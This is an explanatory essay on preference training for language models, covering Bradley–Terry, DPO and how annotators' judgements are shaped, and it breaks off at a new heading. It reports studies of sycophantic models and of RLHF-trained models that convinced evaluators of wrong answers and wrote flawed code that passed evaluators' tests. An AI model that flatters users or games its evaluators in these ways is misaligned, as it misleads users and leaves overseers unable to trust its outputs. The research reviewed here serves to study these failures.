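# Matching language-model training to how people form preferences

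## What preference training assumes about the people who give feedback

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. All later training, which shapes how the model answers, is called post-training. Part of post-training relies on human judgement. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and an algorithm makes answers like the marked one more probable. The algorithm needs a formula that relates people's choices to the qualities they value. Most of the field uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is also used to rank chess players and wines.

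Since 2023, several research groups have proposed replacements for the standard formula that more closely match how people judge. Some use regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Others borrow from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which losses weigh more than gains. Other researchers try to write down the rules of thumb that people use when they compare things. When one of these methods beats the standard one, the reason may be its closer match to human judgement or something else that changed along with the formula, and it is hard to tell which.

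### Where people still supply the signal

For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the answer, and developers can reward the model for passing. This training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not require anyone's opinion. Developers use preferences when a task has no right answer. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, because no program can check which is better. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also count safety-critical decisions, customer service and educational reasoning among the tasks that call for preferences, because a reliable checker for any of these is difficult or impossible to specify.

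Taehyun Cho, one of that paper's two lead authors, goes further in a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a grants platform. He writes that AI judges and automatic checks are replacing human feedback on code and mathematics, and that people will mostly judge how a task went along the way, such as the quality of service an AI agent gave. He is asking for money to work on this, so his forecast should be treated with some caution. Demand for human comparisons does look healthy, at least for evaluating models. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that began as a public site where people vote between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

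The pair format is now also used for data that no person judged. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For instruction following, they can sample one answer to "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", sample another without the instruction about case, and use a few lines of code to confirm which answer is in lowercase. Lambert notes that in narrow domains like these, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality. But when a program supplies the label, nobody has formed a preference, so if an objective that models human judgement more closely improves results on such data, the gain must have another cause. AI judges are a less clear case, since they were trained on human text and often follow a rubric that a person wrote.

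### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \Pr(\text{the person prefers } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

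Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Chess Elo ratings follow the same formula in different units. Nobody observes the scores directly, so statisticians estimate them by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

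In a chess league the same players meet again and again. Answers from a language model are nearly all new, so a table of scores would be useless, and developers train a network to produce a score for any answer. This network is the reward model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction, developers take a language model that has already learned from good demonstrations, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to minimise

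$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

on average over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's interface for early Claude models, for example, had an eight-point scale. Lambert says that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The Bradley–Terry model then bases the score gap between two answers on how consistently people prefer one to the other. If people pick A over B 73 times in 100, the gap is about 1; if they pick it 95 times in 100, the gap is about 3. An answer that everyone finds very slightly better would therefore get a much higher score.

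### Maximising the score without drifting away

Developers next train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this role a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The objective has two parts,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

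where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Fitting the reward model and then maximising this objective together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people judged. Under enough optimisation, the policy finds answers that score well for bad reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, applied the penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) to limit this over-optimisation. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$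 of 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise. Both projects maximised the objective with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) still presents this objective as the common form of RLHF.

### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

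$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Define a new policy that reweights the reference policy by the reward,

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ as whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

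$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting that into the sum gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is never above zero and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. If there are only two possible answers, and they start out equally likely but differ by one unit of reward, their probabilities under $\pi_r$ are 73% and 27% when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000.

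Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a loss that anyone can compute from a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

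*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and steadier training, but the method did not change what training assumes about annotators. Rafailov and colleagues point out that their procedure amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model with the reward written differently, so it keeps any flaws in how that model describes people.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one pair, the log-probability ratio is 2.0 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one. The policy in training then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gave it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. Multiplying the log ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. The predicted preference is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.574$, or about 0.55. Before training, when policy and reference were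 identical, the prediction was 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of 20 but raised the predicted preference by only 0.074. To predict 0.9, the difference between the log ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 22. Over a few hundred tokens, this takes only a small change at each token, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens.

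Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta$ times the probability that the model currently gives to the reverse ordering. For this pair that is 0.1 × 0.426, or about 0.043. The weight shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the annotator's ordering and grows as it favors the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model can degenerate. However, the weight is just as large when the model disagrees with a mistaken label as when the model itself is mistaken.

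### Policy, value, Q-function and advantage

DPO in this form treats a whole answer as one action. Several competing methods treat an answer, or a robot's movement, as a series of steps, and describing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* defines these terms for text: the state is the prompt plus the response so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is a complete response. Other work treats a whole line of reasoning as one action.

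For example, a model halfway through an arithmetic problem can split the multiplication into easier parts or guess. Setting aside the KL penalty for now, it receives no reward until the end, when it gets 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

| Next step | Chance that the current policy takes it | Success rate if the current policy finishes | Success rate if the best policy finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
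| Split the multiplication | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use $V$ and $Q$ for the value functions. The Q-function gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then following a given policy. Under the current policy, it is 0.9 for splitting and 0.3 for guessing. The value $V$ of the state is the average over the actions the policy might take, which is 0.6 here. An action's advantage is $Q - V$, so splitting has an advantage of +0.3 and guessing −0.3. Under the best policy, the state's value is 1.0, and the optimal advantage is 0 for splitting and −0.2 for guessing. Guessing loses only 0.2 because the best policy often recovers from a guess by going back and checking.

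An annotator might have to compare the two steps before either has produced a result. The partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected so far, is zero for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The difference looks small to an annotator who imagines an expert continuing from each step, but large to one who imagines the current model continuing. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) defines regret as what the best policy would achieve minus what the policy that produced the behaviour does achieve, which for the guess is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

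The KL penalty adds a twist. If the value functions count the penalty as a cost, Kim and colleagues show, the optimal policy at each step satisfies

$$\alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$. The log ratio that stands in for the reward of a whole answer in DPO is, for a single step, an optimal advantage. One and the same expression therefore fits two different accounts of what an annotator reports, and the algebra of a loss cannot by itself settle which account is true.

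### What the loss takes for granted about people

Read as a description of a person, the DPO loss amounts to four claims.

Preference training assumes that every answer has one stable score. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the odds multiply (4 × 4 = 16) and the model must predict that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. It cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that someone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, chooses as if maximising one number. He argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. Even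 if he is right, a single score could still predict most choices well enough, since the theorem gives conditions for an exact fit, so the size of the departures from those conditions needs to be measured.

Preference training assumes that an annotator's judgement depends only on what the annotator sees. The score $r(x,y)$ is computed from a prompt and an answer, and leaves out the rival answer, its position on the screen, and what the annotator expects to happen next. Leaving out expectations is fairly harmless for finished answers, because a large network can compute almost anything from the text, including a guess at what will happen to a user who follows the advice. It matters more for unfinished behaviour, because the outcome depends on who continues it. Kim and colleagues give the example of two segments, one of which has earned nothing so far but lies on the path to the goal. People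 prefer that segment if they expect a good continuation, but may not if they expect a bad one. Kim and colleagues therefore see a "mechanism-level mismatch" between human judgement and any method that scores the segment alone. They support this with psychological research on how people simulate futures and imagine alternatives. That research is about judgement in general, so separate evidence is needed on whether annotators do the same when they compare a chatbot's answers.

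The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a mistake follows a logistic curve in the gap between the two answers' scores. One way to derive it is to suppose that each score gets an independent random nudge at the moment of judgement, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and that the person picks the higher total. Normally distributed nudges give Thurstone's older model, whose curve is very similar, so the exact shape hardly matters. Both models make the error rate depend only on the score gap, so they ignore fatigue and treat two long proofs as no harder to compare than two jokes with the same gap. An annotator who clicks at random a tenth of the time and is otherwise perfect picks the better answer in 95% of pairs, however wide the gap. The Bradley–Terry prediction approaches 100% as the gap widens, so her mistakes on obvious pairs have a large effect on the scores.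 Finding out what errors annotators actually make requires observing them.

Preference training assumes that annotators share one scale, since it pools everyone's choices and fits a single set of scores. If an annotator gives every answer the same bonus, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but differences in priorities do not cancel. Suppose one person likes short answers and puts the gap between a short and a long one at +2, while another likes detail and puts it at −2. They choose the short answer 88% and 12% of the time, respectively. When their choices are pooled, the rate is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, so the model describes someone indifferent to length, which neither of them is. Lambert lists as an open question whether this sort of disagreement is noise or signal, but the loss already treats it as noise.

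These claims came with mathematics borrowed from other fields. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and an earlier paper he wrote with Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), examines what went wrong in the borrowing. In the lecture, he says that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although costs in control theory are physical and measurable, rewards are a convenient signal to maximise, and preferences are relational and unstable. Reinforcement learning's guarantees hold for a fixed, known reward, whereas RLHF uses a learned reward model that is a noisy approximation of one.

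### Predicting choices and reproducing the process behind them

A preference model can predict people's choices well and still work nothing like a person. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They call a model cognitively faithful if it captures how people decide as well as what they decide, and "faithful" has that sense here. Cho's Manifund proposal uses a related phrase, "cognitive alignment", for "reading human feedback the way people actually produce it". Cousins and colleagues want a model of one person's decisions that others can inspect, while Cho wants a training objective for a language model.

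Cousins and colleagues use the allocation of donor kidneys as their example. When choosing between two patients, some people consider only whether each has any dependents, not how many. A linear model that adds a fixed amount per dependent cannot express this rule. A neural network can match the choices, but its approximation is opaque, which makes the rule hard to see. Their models first transform each feature with a learned rule, then combine the results with a fixed rule, which may be Bradley–Terry. A faithful model can therefore keep that older formula as its last step. In their kidney experiments, these models were about as accurate as earlier ones, or more accurate.

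In medicine, how an AI system reaches a decision affects whether people trust it. One participant in an earlier interview study by Keswani and others said of AI systems that "they don't think like a human". This is a weak reason to change how a language model is trained, because users never see the preference model. A better reason is that two rules can agree on the recorded choices and disagree on new cases. If every patient in the data had either no dependents or one, a linear rule, which gives credit for each dependent, would agree on every pair with a yes-or-no rule, which gives the same credit for any number. Testing on similar pairs could not distinguish them, but for a patient with five dependents the linear rule would give five times as much credit. Preference training tends to reach such cases because it moves the policy towards answers that score higher than the ones people judged.

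Cho makes the bolder claim in the Manifund proposal that a correct model of how people form preferences should let a system learn from far fewer judgements. This is plausible because correct assumptions reduce the data a learner needs, though a flexible network would catch up given enough varied data. A wrong mechanism would increase the data needed, and a mechanism found in experiments on gambles or kidney patients may not apply when a paid annotator compares two long chatbot answers.

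## How annotators judge the answers of language models

The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a noisy reading of a score that the person already had. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that is hard to reconcile with this. They showed people pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Of the 173 participants, 127 contradicted their choices by pricing the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet.

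No single score per bet can produce both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize raises the price they name. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more to them. Slovic later called such preferences "constructed", meaning that people work them out while answering and that how the question is asked affects the result.

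Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group went through a checklist of errors before giving the same kind of score. The second group's scores tracked almost every type of error more closely, so the checklist had changed what people counted as a good answer. Lambert shows five interfaces that developers use, from an eight-point scale to a thumbs-up button, and notes that each affects the preferences it records. He also asks whether repetitive labelling changes the labeller's own preferences, which nobody seems to have settled.

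This doesn't make the labels arbitrary. When Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt, crowdworkers scored them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The way annotators are asked probably matters most when each answer is better in some respect, as will often happen with answers from two competent models.

### Three causes of a bad label

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and an annotator prefers the answer that wrongly says yes. She may care more about something other than accuracy, such as a friendly tone. She may believe the myth. Or she may not know the answer, have only two minutes to decide, and tend to pick the longer answer. The dataset records the same prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer in all three cases.

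An annotator may prefer an answer because she cares about tone, holds a false belief, or took a shortcut. Asking what would change her mind helps tell these cases apart. If she cares about tone, facts won't change her judgment, but different instructions might. A reliable source should correct a false belief, and more time might be enough to keep her from taking a shortcut.

| Why the label is bad | What it looks like in data | What might repair it |
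|---|---|---|
| The annotator wants something else | Choices survive extra time and information, and vary with who is judging and what the instructions ask | Clearer instructions, a different pool of annotators, or new labels |
| The annotator believes something false | Mistakes gather on difficult topics, and many annotators make the same one | Experts, reference material or an automatic check |
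| The annotator uses a shortcut | Choices follow length, tone or layout even when the substance stays the same | More time, smaller judgements, or a correction for the cue |

"Bad" here depends on what the developer wants the labels to measure. If the developer wants them to measure friendliness, the first annotator made no mistake.

### Confident answers and hurried checks

Hosking and colleagues tested one shortcut directly, by varying the tone of answers and watching whether people's factual judgements moved with it. They added hidden instructions to the prompts of five models that were current in 2023 (two Command models from Cohere, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B Chat). Some instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain answer and others for an authoritative one. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers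 carefully checked 300 answers themselves as an estimate of the truth. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers marked as containing a factual error was:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The columns run in opposite directions. A developer who trusted the crowdworkers would conclude that the most assertive answers were the most accurate, when they were the least accurate. The right-hand column is based on only about 60 answers per setting, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for error. Still, the crowdworkers' shortfall grew from about 5 percentage points to about 22, and it is hard to see how these problems would produce such a large increase.

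The working conditions help to explain this. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was a little over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both answers for several kinds of error. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few people could do much of that so quickly.

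Crowdworkers also let one fault in an answer affect how they judged others. They marked the answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, although answering a different question doesn't make a true statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then find errors to match. In their analysis of the overall scores, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less. People may not care much about accuracy in a product description, or they may not have noticed the errors. The second explanation fits the agreement figures better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it was factual.

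Length is harder to classify as a genuine preference or a shortcut. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly traits of an answer are associated with winning a comparison, on a scale where zero means no relation. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert votes, 0.26 in the PRISM dataset, and 0.16 in votes from a public arena. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref but only 0.01 in PRISM. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so some of the preference for length is surely genuine. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, which fits either a preference for detail or a shortcut. Researchers could separate the two by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether it still wins.

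### When a wrong answer persuades

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 wrote one answer that agreed persuasively with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

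The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they can't have chosen wrong answers because they enjoyed being agreed with. More likely, the false answers convinced them. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They also scored the pairs with the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgements. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

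A language model trained on judgements like these can learn to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. 35 evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

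Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the models more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task with a reward model built for that task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. In the first of these set-ups, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

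Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct reading judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The time limit therefore forced evaluators to rely on the model's argument and quotations, which led to false beliefs because the model was better at inventing convincing evidence after RLHF.

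The programming experiment is directly relevant to attempts to model annotators more closely. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human judgements of programs, so they observed their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 for actual correctness. The reward therefore modelled the evaluators' judgements fairly faithfully, but maximising it produced tangled programs that were wrong and still passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

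A faithful preference model is useful if it lets a developer infer from a flawed judgement what the person was trying to judge. But if the developer only maximises the predicted judgement, greater fidelity can mean the model learns people's weaknesses more accurately.

### Annotators with other aims

Some labels look wrong only because the people who gave them had a different purpose. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such purposes without guessing them beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text as a few active features out of many, each of which a researcher can try to describe in words. The method separates the preferences that a dataset could reveal from those that annotators express. For instance, if both answers in every pair are equally polite, nobody can learn from the data whether the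 annotators like politeness. Across seven datasets, a small number of describable features accounted for most of the predictable signal in annotators' preferences.

The features that annotators prefer differ between datasets in ways that more time or better facts would not remove. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of PRISM and of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, dislike them. Visitors to the arena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A visitor who is testing what a model will do has little reason to reward a refusal, and this preference does not rest on a factual error that could be corrected. This is a problem for developers, who end up training a model for the public on the votes of people who came to play with one.

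Paid annotators work from instructions, which should narrow their range of purposes. Lambert asks whether they follow those instructions or their own values. The datasets alone can't show which they do, and disagreement between annotators makes it harder to find out.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Three causes could contribute to it: a user may enjoy agreement, may already believe a false claim in the answer, or may take a familiar opinion as a sign of quality.

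Sharma and colleagues began by showing sycophancy in five assistants from 2023 (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

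Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether an answer won, though no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. However, the regression's belief-matching feature does not distinguish flattery from a good answer that agrees with something true the user said.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all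 three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. That conclusion seems fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it is harder to reconcile with the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to imagine that they had written the requests. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has a reason to want to hear that the sister was wrong. The Arena figure is what one would expect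 if voters want validation for themselves, but the comparison can't prove that this is the reason, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

Even where annotators reward flattery, preference training may add little to the sycophancy a model has already learned. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and the stage in which the model imitates example answers. SmolLM3's score for social sycophancy, for example, rose from 41.2% to 76.6% during the imitation stage, then fell to 74.2% during preference training. Sharma and colleagues also noticed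 sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

This is good evidence that the preference stage of these recipes is not to blame, but weaker evidence about human annotators. Tülu 3, for instance, used GPT-4o to rate many of the answers from which it built preference pairs. A model trained on millions of votes from its own users might behave differently.

### What the repairs can fix

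When annotators make independent errors, collecting more labels helps only if each annotator is right more than half the time. A majority vote of five annotators is right 84% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if a persuasive answer lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40%. After RLHF, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were in roughly the second position. Extra votes would have made the majority less accurate. The evaluators needed more time with the passage, or help from someone who had read it.

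Filtering has a similar limit. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a reward model re-score the pairs in five open datasets. In four of them it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. They combined these scores with ratings of prompt quality and other signals to build a training set that was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. Many of the original labels came from GPT-4 or from averaged ratings, so the disagreement is weak evidence of human error in particular. The reward model had also learned from preference data. It can catch a label that departs from the usual pattern, but if a confident tone misleads most annotators, the model has probably learned the same preference and will not filter out those labels.

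When annotators and a developer want different things, the developer can overrule the annotators. Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples in the arena data and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. The gain is impressive, but relabelling replaces the voters' aims with the developer's, and the data can't be used to decide whose aims should count. Sharma and colleagues took a gentler approach with the Claude 2 reward model. They placed a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation, and selecting answers by the resulting scores gave more truthful results. The reward model could evidently detect some of the flattery it had been rewarding.

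AI judges can make these mistakes too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using AI judges whose scoring rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when it was trained with rubrics that played down those values. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that this problem can occur, but not how often it does.

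A better preference model can help most when annotators rely on shortcuts. If they give extra credit for length, for example, a developer can estimate that credit and remove it when scoring new answers, provided the data include bad long answers and good short ones. An annotator's false belief is much harder to correct for, because the label doesn't record what the annotator knew. Even a perfect model of an annotator's unwanted aim gives no reason to serve that aim or ignore it.

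### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that even the preferences of well-informed, unhurried and careful annotators would be the wrong target. A ranking of options leaves out why a person values them, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. Utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so it gives no way to judge which are acceptable. Lambert points to older doubts of the same kind. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman wrote in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want it, but a record of his choice to smoke captures only the first preference.

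Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role. The people affected would negotiate those standards. For example, many pupils would rather have the answer than a hint, but a good tutor often gives the hint anyway. Training an AI tutor on pupils' choices would therefore make it a worse tutor, even if the record of those choices were perfect.

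One reply is that somebody has to apply the standard by judging which of two answers is better tutoring, and comparing pairs is a practical way to collect that judgement. Developers already do something like this. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On this view, the label records how well an answer meets a standard, and an annotator who picks the answer she personally enjoys has misunderstood the job.

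The reply saves the method by giving up the idea that annotators' personal preferences have authority in themselves. It also relies heavily on the instructions, and Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether commercial models follow them, because companies keep the process closed. The choice of preference model also becomes less obvious, because an annotator who is checking an answer against a rulebook may not be weighing gains and losses as prospect theory describes.

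## What comparisons can reveal about the person choosing

The label on the two knuckle-cracking answers does not show why the annotator preferred the wrong one. With enough labels, a developer could predict her choices very well. To train a model on what she was trying to judge, the developer also needs to know what she values and how those values lead to her choices. The developer has to infer both from the same labels.

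In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a record of someone's behaviour, however long, is not enough to determine their preferences. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers from a person's actions what rewards that person is pursuing. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything else about the person, including false beliefs, habits and biases. If $\pi$ stands for what the person would do in every situation, a planner and reward function together explain the behaviour when $p(R) = \pi$.

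### One choice, opposite goals

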